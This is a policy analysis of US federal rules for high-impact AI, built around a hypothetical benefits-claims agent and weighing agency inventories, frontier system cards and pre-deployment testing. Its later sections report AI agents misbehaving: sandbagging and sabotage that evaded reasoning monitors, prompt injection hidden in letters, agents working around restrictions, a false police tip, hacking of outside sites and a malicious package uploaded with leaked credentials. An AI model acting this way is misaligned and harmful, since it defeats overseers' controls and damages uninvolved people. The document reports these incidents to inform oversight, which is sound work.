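OPM's hiring examples mostly avoid this problem, because applicants write their own résumés and an AI summary does not change them. OPM wants agencies to ensure that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. When an agent gathers the evidence, it is unclear whether "source documents" means the documents in the file or the ones a caseworker would have found. If the inquiry is meant to be functional, the second reading seems better, because the agent selected the facts that justified the suspension. On that reading, many uses of agents to assemble files would be high-impact, however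 carefully an official read the files.

OMB's wording can be read to include or exclude an agent that contributes many small outputs to a decision. The test is whether the output was "a" principal basis for the decision, so the agent's work can qualify even if the official's judgment was another. But OMB also tells agencies to evaluate the AI's "specific output", which may lead them to consider 40 small outputs one at a time. The European Commission would instead consider the linked actions together. An American agency could reach the same result by treating the finished file as the output.

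Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. She told FedScoop that this line is much easier to draw (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). It would immediately cover the claims agent, but probably also the program that translates a claimant's letter and perhaps the one that sorts the post, so agencies would write many assessments of little value.

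An agency could also measure the agent's influence. It would give a few hundred claims to officials who do their own searches without seeing the agent's file, and compare their decisions with those of officials who use it. Because officials disagree with each other anyway, the agency would also need to measure how often two officials working without the agent disagree. If they disagree on 4% of claims, and an official using the agent's file disagrees with one working without it on 12%, the extra eight percentage points are a rough measure of how much the agent changes decisions. An agency with that result would struggle to argue that the agent only provides support.

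### What agencies' inventories show

OMB's latest consolidated inventory covers 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the overall figures. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analyses the classifications and, for the just over 1,000 uses it could match, compares the entries with those from the previous year.

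| Uses in the 2025 inventory | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All individually reported uses | 3,611 | Global Government Forum |
| Deployed or in a pilot | 1,818 | Global Government Forum |
| High-impact | 445 (12.3%) | Brookings |
| Presumed high-impact, but the agency decided otherwise | 110 | FedScoop |
| Matched uses that lost their high-risk label after 2024 | 32 | Brookings |
| Matched uses that gained one | 8 | Brookings |

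In 2024, agencies classed 351 uses, or 16.5% of the total, as rights- or safety-impacting. The number of uses subject to the minimum practices has therefore grown while their share has fallen. (GovExec reported overall growth of 105% and Brookings 69%, apparently because they started from different totals for 2024.) About 85% of the matched uses labelled high-risk in 2024 kept that label, so most agencies haven't simply relabelled everything.

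The stated reason for more than half of the 32 that lost it was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory at Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow".

The share of AI uses that departments classify as high-impact also varies more than their work would suggest. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, the share was 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security. At Health and Human Services (HHS) it was two uses out of nearly 450, and the department had excluded 13 others that OMB presumes to be high-impact.

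One of the systems HHS excluded is an agent from Palantir. When border officials separate a child from a parent, they must send information about the parent to the department's refugee office, where it arrives as a block of free text. The agent extracts the details and checks whether anything is missing so that staff can follow up. HHS classed it as safety-impacting in 2024 but now considers it too narrow to be a principal basis for any decision, because it only extracts data from notices.

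HHS may be right, and FedScoop said that the entries don't establish a misclassification. But this resembles the claims file problem. If the agent misses a gap in a notice, nobody may think to ask for the missing information, and no official will have made a decision that anyone could review. Anex-Ries pointed out that the department's justification was two sentences long, which is too short for an outsider to judge.

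Homeland Security used similar reasoning for ELITE, another Palantir tool. FedScoop reported that the department said the tool's outputs were limited to address data and weren't a principal basis for decisions. Even so, the addresses can determine which homes officers visit.

### Counting the agents

It is hard to find out how many of the 3,611 uses are agents. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* found "multiple" agentic uses at HHS but gave no total. A year earlier, there had been only a handful across the whole government. The examples were mostly modest, and none resembled an agent that handles 1,000 benefit claims a day. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was piloting OpenAI's Deep Research to write reports, and an internal study had rated 94% of prompts as successful. Other parts of HHS were developing agents to help answer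 freedom-of-information requests and staff questions about ethics rules.

Later inventories will include more agents. In October 2026 a federal fund for modernising technology announced four investments at the departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation. The $83 million is for agentic AI and faster environmental reviews, among other things (Will 2026, *New TMF investments*).

OMB's inventory form doesn't help much in assessing an agent's uses. OMB asks about the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor and its data, but not which tools it can call or what it can do without approval. A reader couldn't tell from these answers whether the claims agent drafts suspensions or carries them out.

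Agencies can also report general-purpose tools on a shorter list, where OMB lets them group 20 widespread uses, including drafting documents, writing code, sorting email and booking travel. HHS, for instance, used this list to report an xAI service for first drafts and social media posts. An agency must still report any high-impact use individually, but it can do so only if it knows about the use. An OMB official told FedScoop that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major AI chatbot. If one of those employees starts pasting in benefit claims, the chatbot will still be listed under drafting documents.

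The entries for high-impact uses are often incomplete too. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information on managing risks. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* noted that Homeland Security's risk management fields appeared to be more than 80% empty.

The department posted a fuller version in July 2026, three months after OMB's deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had generally completed those fields. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its description of the tool's safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement returned a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, to pilot status and removed its risk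 information. It also disclosed that a high-impact translation tool had been running for a year while the inventory listed it as not yet deployed.

Auditors have found AI uses missing from agency inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the tax service's inventory of 126 active uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the inventory left out several AI tools for building criminal cases, and that more than a quarter of its entries didn't explain how the AI would benefit the agency. One research group at the tax service had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, which probably made the inventory harder to maintain. GAO also found that the Small Business Administration didn't publish an inventory until March 2026, and its officials couldn't determine why.

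Almost all of these failures involve ordinary AI, so they aren't evidence that agents are harder to assess. But they weaken the case for leaving the existing rules unchanged, because those rules start from a list of uses that agencies struggle to maintain even when every new use requires a new system.

### Comparing assessments with logs

The dispute about whether agencies can assess agents in advance is largely empirical. Reviewers could compare an agency's pre-deployment assessment with logs of what the agent did over the next six months. For a sample of claims, they would mark every action that fell outside the purpose or the classes of action in the assessment. They would also trace each wrongly stopped payment to its cause and check whether the assessment had described anything like it.

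The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose the agent does something unforeseen in one claim out of 1,000, or about once a day. A random sample of 1,000 claims has a 63% chance of including such a case, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. At 40 actions per claim, 3,000 claims would produce 120,000 log entries, so reviewers would need software to sort them and would have to check that software too.

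They should do the same for a single-purpose system, such as a fraud score, because assessments of those miss things too. If the agent's assessment had missed 30% of the causes of wrongly stopped payments and the fraud score's had missed 25%, the critics would have a weak case. Their case would be much stronger if the agent's figure were far higher, or if it rose from month to month as staff gave the agent new instructions. The seriousness of what reviewers found outside the assessment would also matter, since a thousand unforeseen but harmless database queries would be less worrying than three unforeseen suspensions.

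Outsiders can't easily do this work, because the logs contain claimants' personal details and agencies don't have to publish their assessments. Langevin notes that the Department of Labor has introduced a framework and a form for impact assessments, but the assessment itself doesn't appear to be public. GAO or an agency's inspector general could probably get both sets of records. The benefits agency could do a smaller version of the work itself, since OMB requires it to update the assessment periodically and it will have the logs by then.

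## What frontier model evaluations measure and what the rules ask for

A benefits office that has to write an impact assessment for its agent wants to know how often the agent will stop the wrong person's payments. It will probably ask the vendor for evidence, and the vendor will probably send a system card. OpenAI and Anthropic published at least five of these in the eleven weeks from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The cards contain far more about the models than the office could find out by itself. But developers designed most of the tests in them to learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, or whether it might act against the people running it.

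### What the developers test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about two pages on health questions and about fifty, from 20 to 70, on whether the model respects restrictions, whether it deceives its users, and how well monitoring software can follow what it is doing. The assessment of dangerous capabilities comes next, and none of the nine chapters before it is about differences between demographic groups.

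Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two forms in which the company sells its newest model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards, is available to approved organisations. Google DeepMind publishes full results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards, which can contain little detail. The card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to an earlier model's card for information on acceptable usage, which OMB tells agencies to request.

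Some of the most elaborate tests are in biology. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an Anthropic trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on one of two research scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders scored the teams' reports and estimated that reproducing them without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It also concluded that the model hadn't reached its second, more serious threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would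 have met that threshold.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. It uses this rating for models that can find new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, without a person directing each step. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models have the same rating.

Developers also test how far a model could automate AI research, since faster research could bring every other danger sooner. A benefits office doesn't need the results of these tests. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI has doubled the pace of its own development for a sustained period. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it hadn't. In early November, METR estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times, and Mowshowitz objected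 to Anthropic's decision that its new model was still below the threshold for this risk.

A benefits agency should read the evaluations of deception and cheating. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and counted flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The model received about half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another of OpenAI's deception tests involves a broken search tool. A similar problem could arise in benefits work, where an agent that can't reach the wage database should tell the caseworker so, not report that it found no second employer.

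OpenAI also reports that when its researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade the software that monitors its written reasoning, the model could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. This matters to an office that plans to rely on automatic alerts, although a claims agent would not normally be instructed to hide anything.

### Instructions hidden in letters

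One kind of frontier evaluation, which tests for indirect prompt injection, is almost directly useful to a benefits office. In this attack, someone puts instructions into material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, in the hope that the agent will follow them. An AI agent that handles claims reads many letters from strangers, and any of them could include a line in white text telling it to mark the claim as verified or to copy another claimant's file into its reply.

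OpenAI tests for this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training. The score is the share of all attempts that the model resists. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, compared with 96.23% for the previous model, so the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18.

If ten of the office's 1,000 daily claims contained an attack as good as the ones in the test, one would succeed about every three days at the old rate and once in nearly seven weeks at the new rate. An office with no security researchers couldn't have measured this itself, and the result is a good reason to prefer the newer model. What a successful attack could do depends on the agent's permissions, which OpenAI can't know.

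### Whether the agent can do the work

Developers publish many figures on task success. The best known for general work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's score as 41.3%, alongside competitors' results.

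| Test | Kind of work | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | 41.3% | 20.8% | Not given |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work, marked against a rubric | 66.1% | 52.0% | 61.8% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (part of the set) | Operating a computer | 89.3% | 79.5% | 81.5% |

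The progress on freelance work is remarkable, but it is hard to predict from these scores how well a model would handle benefit claims. The same model scores 41% on one test and 89% on another, and its score in a claims office might be close to either or outside that range. Freelance projects may well be harder than a routine claim. They also differ in kind, because a client who dislikes a logo can send it back, while a claimant may not know why her money has stopped. The index measures quality against a professional's work, but a claims office must also consider whether the work was lawful.

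These scores also count all failures the same way. An agent that gives up on a difficult claim and passes it to a caseworker fails the task, as does an agent that confidently but wrongly suspends the payment. The office would much prefer the first agent, even if it had a lower score.

### Bias

In its section on bias and integrity, Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor and scored slightly lower on election integrity, though within the margin of error. A test of political even-handedness typically compares how a model handles matching requests from opposite sides of a dispute. Such tests are reasonable and suit OMB's 2025 memo on buying language models, which is largely about political neutrality, but they have little to do with whether an agent misreads letters from people who write in Spanish more often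 than other letters.

OpenAI tests how its model treats one group, users under 18. In all six categories, which include self-harm and eating disorders, GPT-6 Astra followed the stricter standards for teenagers better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. These tests check whether the model treats a group differently in order to protect it, while a benefits office would need to test whether the agent treats people differently when it shouldn't.

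### Tests by outsiders

Much of the best evidence comes from organisations that don't sell models. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the organisation got access on 26 October, including to an early version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. That version rarely refused on a benchmark of requests for help evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this within four days, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request.

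The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the model lacked only a second layer of protection. Still, a benefits office could have tested the model on ten years of old claims without finding the fault, because people applying for benefits don't ask how to evade biological screening. The strongest argument for frontier evaluations in their current form is that some dangers are rare and need specialists to look for them, and a developer can fix them once for every customer.

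### The software around the model

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most evaluations to the rules on high-risk AI, because it builds many of its scenarios around the uses that the EU AI Act lists. Its agents work in a simulated office where they can list, read and write files. A simulated colleague asks for several harmless edits and then, at some point in the sequence, for a risky one. In a benefits office, a supervisor might ask the agent to tidy up some letter templates and then to cut the waiting period before a suspension from 14 days to three.

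The agent fails only if the file ends up in a state that the researchers had defined as unsafe, regardless of what it writes to the colleague. This is sensible because a refusal doesn't help if the agent has already changed the file. The nine models made the unsafe change 44.4% of the time across 157 sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so least often, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite most often, at 92.9%. They rejected only five of 1,020 harmless control requests, so the safer models weren't simply refusing everything. Most of the models are smaller or older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so we probably can't infer much about today's best agents from these percentages.

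A more lasting result concerns what engineers call the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and limits. Bisconti and colleagues describe an agent as

$$S = (M, H, E),$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness and $E$ the environment it works in, such as a set of files. Then they kept some models the same and changed the harness. GPT-5.3 made the unsafe change in only 3.8% of cases when it ran in one based on Codex, but it also did less of the harmless work. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed close to its original score in Claude Code, at 24.4%.

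System cards mainly describe $M$. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, to learn whether the model is safe on its own. That is reasonable for a developer, but OMB's practices apply to the use, which includes the harness and the environment. Two offices could buy the same model, read the same card and end up with agents that behave quite differently.

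Even the model may differ from the one the office expects, because Anthropic's safeguards pass many of Fable 5.2's queries on biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. An unemployment claim is unlikely to trigger them, but a disability claim from someone who fell ill in a laboratory might, and then another model could read the letter. The office would need to know how its vendor had set up the fallback and to include a few such claims in its tests.

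### Whether benchmarks fit government work

Published benchmarks are another possible source of evidence. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked for ones that would help an official decide whether to use an agent. They drew on seven theories from public administration and the study of automation, and concluded that a good benchmark should

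- test meaningful tasks and link them into a process, so that a mistake in one affects the next;
- use realistic tasks, in roughly the proportions in which they occur;
- cover work that public bodies do, or that is subject to the same requirements;
- report what the agent costs to run;
- report some measure of fairness.

The first two matter a great deal for the claims agent. Rystrøm and colleagues cite research on earlier failures of automated government, including the Dutch benefits scandal and MIDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. Researchers have often criticised these projects for concentrating on the decision and neglecting the steps before and after it. A benchmark that tested only whether an agent could judge eligibility from a complete file would have the same flaw, because it would not detect an agent's error in filing a pay slip under the wrong heading 20 steps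 earlier.

They searched research archives and major conference proceedings for papers on benchmarks for language-model agents, and found more than 1,300. That was too many to read closely, so they had a language model label each one against the criteria. To check its labels, they labelled 54 papers by hand, with two people on each.

No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 1.9% of the papers reported a fairness measure and 20.7% reported cost, while 77.6% reported neither. Only eight benchmarks tested a linked process specific to the public sector, and these covered judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, but not benefit claims.

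The language model's labels for whether a benchmark tested a linked process often differed from the human experts' labels. Agreement was only 29.2%, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect agreement. Rystrøm and colleagues reply that the model was generally more generous than the experts, so fewer benchmarks probably meet the criteria than its labels suggest. The model was more generous on linked processes and realism, but it was stricter on relevance to the public sector. It accepted 15.2% of the hand-checked papers, while the experts accepted 23.5%, so it may have excluded some benchmarks that officials could use.

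The main finding still holds, because only one paper in the whole collection reported both cost and fairness, and the model agreed well with the experts on those two criteria. But the finding depends heavily on requiring both at once. One of the eight public-sector benchmarks, by Shen and colleagues on judicial work, does report fairness and may fall short mainly on cost, which an office could work out for itself.

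The fairness criterion is also lenient in that Rystrøm and colleagues checked whether a paper had any fairness measure, not whether the measure was suitable. One of their good examples is MAPS, which runs agents on tasks in 11 languages and compares the results. This would help an office whose claimants write in several languages, but it wouldn't show whether the agent makes more mistakes with older claimants or people who change jobs often.

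They suggest using the criteria to judge how strong a signal a benchmark gives, and treating whatever the benchmark lacks as a limit on what an official can infer from it. They don't conclude that other benchmarks are worthless. Tests of using office software or following a prescribed format can still measure abilities that public bodies need.

### The minimum practices and the nearest evaluations

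OMB's seven current practices often call for several kinds of evidence, so the table divides the practices by what the benefits office would have to find out.

| Minimum practice | What the office needs to know | Nearest published evaluation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | How often the agent handles a claim correctly | Remote Labor Index, AutomationBench | Real claims, benefits law and the office's own tools |
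| Impact assessment: data | Whether the data suits the purpose | A general description of the training data | Any measure of how well it covers benefit claims, or of errors in the wage database |
| Impact assessment: disparities | Whether some groups suffer more errors | Political even-handedness, MAPS | Error rates by age, race, sex, disability and so on |
| Impact assessment: harm | How many people lose money wrongly, and for how long | Tests for destructive actions and unsafe changes to files | Any count of the people affected, or of what it costs them |
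| Ongoing monitoring: performance | Whether an update makes the agent worse at claims | Scores for successive models on the same tests | The same claims, before and after the update |
| Ongoing monitoring: security | Whether a letter can take control of the agent | Tests of hidden instructions | The office's own documents and permissions |
| Operator training | Whether staff notice the agent's mistakes | None | A test of the staff |
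| Human oversight | Whether an official with the agent decides better than one without it | The Mythos 5.2 biology trial | Caseworkers, and a comparison group without the AI |
| Remedies and appeals | Whether wrongly treated claimants get their money back | None | Records of reviews and reversals |
| Feedback | What people complain about | OpenAI's tests on false answers that users had flagged | Complaints from claimants, who aren't the users |

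Of the rules' requirements, frontier model evaluations cover security best. Some of the gaps elsewhere aren't the developers' fault, because some requirements concern the office using the model. No test of a model could show whether an office trains its staff properly or answers appeals.

Published evaluations would have given agencies almost no help with the tests for disparities that OMB used to require. Now that OMB has dropped that requirement, an office could comply without ever measuring whether its agent stops more payments to one group than another.

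The cards contain very little about data quality. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's training data as diverse and says it was filtered, in part to reduce personal information. That doesn't help an office judge whether the model has learned what an ordinary overlap between two jobs looks like. Poor data at the office, which no developer has seen, is at least as likely to cause errors as poor training data.

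The biology trial comes close to measuring what the rules ask for. It measures what people can do with an AI, and human oversight depends on the same thing because an official and an agent reach the decision together. But much of its evidence on what people could have done without the model came from graders' estimates and the participants' own opinions, and people tend to judge this poorly. A benefits office could instead have officials decide cases with and without the agent, then have a reviewer mark both sets of decisions without knowing which was which.

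### What the developers claim for their tests

Developers could fairly say that this doesn't count against their evaluations, which they don't offer as proof that an agent treats claimants well. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is explicitly about severe risks from high-impact capabilities. OpenAI warns that it built its hardest safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. In a 9 September update, it added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

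They could also say that nobody could do what the table seems to ask. A developer would need the data, the law and the tools for each of the thousands of uses that agencies report, and privacy rules would prevent agencies from sharing much of the data. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing the context, which only the agency knows.

This defence seems right, but it only works if agencies do their own tests. A system card is long, technical and free, and an overworked official could easily file one as evidence of pre-deployment testing. OMB still expects an agency to test the service itself when it can't access the model, and a good score on freelance projects can't replace that test.

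The numbers in a card can also change after publication. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's results on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly. OpenAI recorded the correction openly, but an office that had copied the first figures into its impact assessment would still have had to notice the change.

### What the office would have to measure itself

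The most useful test would probably be to run the agent on old claims in a copy of the office's own systems and count its mistakes. The office could borrow a few techniques from frontier evaluators. In Bio-Probe, one of OpenAI's newer biology tests, a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the data, which consists of 21 results that seven academics hadn't yet made public. The model can't have learned those results in training, and the agent can't have learned the outcomes of old benefit claims either, as long as the vendor never gets them. The office could also adopt an idea from Bisconti and colleagues and score the final state of the file and the payment rather than rely on the agent's summary.

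Finding a difference between groups takes more claims than finding an average. Suppose the agent wrongly recommends suspension for 4% of claimants who write in English and 6% of those who write in another language, and one claimant in ten belongs to the second group. The overall error rate is

$$0.9 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 6\% = 4.2\%.$$

A report that the agent is right 95.8% of the time would hide that one group's error rate is 50% higher than the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, the office would need about 1,900 claims from each group. If it picked claims at random, it would have to go through about 19,000 to find enough from the smaller group. Sampling that group deliberately would take much less work, but it requires records that show who belongs to the group, which may not exist for race or disability.

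The office would also learn what the agent costs, which the impact assessment has to include. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for Fable 5.2 and $40 per million output tokens. If a claim took 300,000 tokens in and 10,000 out, it would cost $2.80, or $2,800 a day for the whole office. But an agent rereads much of the same file at every step, and Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens for text it has stored from an earlier step. If 250,000 of the 300,000 input tokens came from storage, the cost would fall to about 85 cents a claim. The office could find its actual cost only by running a trial with its own files.

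Offices should not each have to build such a test from scratch. Rystrøm and colleagues want researchers to produce benchmarks for public-sector work, and benefit claims would be an obvious place to start. But a fully public set of claims would soon end up in training data, and even anonymised claims might identify people. It may be better for one federal body to keep the claims private, run each new model on them and share the results with every office that uses the model. Different benefits have different rules, so the body would need several sets of claims, and someone would have to update them whenever the law changed.

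## Whether tests before deployment predict what an agent does in service

A benefits office that has run its agent on several thousand old claims knows how often the agent got those claims wrong. But the office needs to know how often the agent will get next month's claims wrong, when its letters will go to claimants and its suspensions will stop their payments.

In its 2024 memo, OMB wrote that test conditions should mirror actual use "as closely as possible". Agencies had to test both the AI and the components that relied on it, and to take account of feedback from the staff who operated it and the people it affected. They were not supposed to use the AI unless the results showed that the benefits would follow and the risks were under control. The 2025 memo still requires testing before deployment, but it uses "real-world" to describe the expected outcomes that agencies' plans for reducing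 risk must reflect, rather than the test conditions. An office could arguably comply by testing its agent in quite artificial conditions and then writing down what it expects to happen in actual use.

The newer wording is weaker, but the older wording would never have been easy to follow for an agent, because no test before deployment can fully match actual use.

### Why realistic tests are harder for an agent

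An office can test a fraud classifier on live claims without affecting anyone. It computes a score for every claim that arrives in March, locks the scores away, lets caseworkers decide the claims as usual, and compares the two in September. (Even this isn't perfect, since the office only learns about fraud in the claims that somebody investigated.)

The same method fails for an agent once it takes an action that the original caseworker did not. Suppose the office replays the claim of the woman with two employers. The caseworker phoned her old employer, so the file contains a note of that call. The agent instead writes to her asking for pay slips. Nobody sent her that letter at the time, so nobody knows how she would have answered. The test can continue only if someone invents a reply, and the agent's next 30 actions depend on that reply.

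| Way of testing the agent | What the office learns | What it misses | Risk to claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old claims in a copy of the office's systems | Whether the agent reads files and applies the rules correctly | How people respond to what the agent does | Privacy only |
| Old claims, with a second model playing the claimant | How the agent handles replies | Whether real claimants reply like that | Privacy only |
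| Live claims, with the agent's actions held back | How it handles today's claims, up to the first action held back | Everything after that action | Very little, if caseworkers don't see its output |
| A small number of live claims, with real actions | How the whole process works | Rare errors, until the numbers are large | Wrongly stopped payments |

An office would be sensible to go through these in order. But only the last fully meets the 2024 standard, and it involves letting the agent act on people before anyone knows whether that is safe.

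Article 60 of the AI Act lets providers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market, generally with the informed consent of the people involved, and only if the system's decisions can be effectively reversed and disregarded. A test in which the agent drafts suspensions would probably qualify, but it is less clear that one in which it stops payments would, because the office can restore the money but not undo a missed rent payment.

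### What happened when tests reached real websites

In 2026 several AI developers found that agents they were testing had acted on outsiders' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of case. Its model Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government bodies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders can't easily check this because it didn't name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities.

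One case became public anyway. Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the killer.

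Anthropic's instructions had ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A benefits office could easily make a similar mistake by forbidding its agent to change a claimant's bank details or contact her landlord, but overlooking the online form for reporting suspected fraud to another department.

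Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard of the tip when Anthropic notified them on 7 October. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the 81-day delay unacceptable. The claims agent would have handled 81,000 claims in that time.

Claude also submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before the final step. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Claude filed visa forms during tests. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In a benefits office, if the wage database rejected its query, a persistent agent might look for another way in, such as a login someone had left in a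 shared file.

OpenAI made a similar disclosure on 25 September. Its agents had accessed public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, along with data from the Census Bureau. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the company found no use of the Commission's credentials, no changes to its systems and no access to non-public information.

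Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, but couldn't clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI.

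The worst cases came from tests of hacking ability, in which an evaluator asks a model to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet and run it without the usual safeguards on hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

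In four other incidents, Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

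None of these were agency deployments under OMB's rules. Most were the developers' own training runs, evaluations and internal work, and the British test was a government evaluation of a commercial model. In the hacking tests, evaluators had told the models to attack something. OpenAI said the British conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. So the nine runs in 43 can't be used to estimate how often a claims agent would misbehave. The Philadelphia case is closer to office work, since the model had an innocuous job and a list of prohibitions. But it is a single run of a small model, and Anthropic hasn't given a rate that an office could apply to its own agent.

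They do show that realistic tests can harm people who never agreed to take part. OMB's memos wouldn't have protected the Philadelphia police, because the memos bind federal agencies that use AI, and the police were affected by a test someone else ran.

### The cost of sealing tests off

The organisations responded by restricting internet access. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reported this change. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. The AI Security Institute no longer connects its hacking tests to the internet by default.

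This was the right decision, but it makes the tests less like the conditions agents meet in service. Developers sell agents that browse the web, fill in forms and send email, and they will now learn less before release about how those agents treat other people's websites. They can build copies of websites, but a copy contains only the situations that somebody thought to include. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in the hacking tests. It had never run an exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real. It has since added one, and it says that building evaluations that represent behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

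A benefits office can build a realistic test more easily than the developers can. Its agent uses perhaps a dozen tools, and the office controls most of them, so it doesn't need a copy of the internet. It could block the agent from the open web both in testing and in service so that the two match. The wage database is harder to reproduce because another department owns it and would have to supply a test version with the same late entries and duplicate records as the real one. A cleaned-up version would omit the kind of data that leads an agent to mistake an ordinary change of jobs for fraud.

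### How much a clean test proves

Suppose each of the agent's 40 actions on a claim succeeds 99% of the time, and that the failures are independent of each other. The share of claims with no error at all is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67.$$

About 330 of the day's 1,000 claims would contain at least one error. For 99% of claims to be free of errors, the agent could fail only about once in 4,000 actions.

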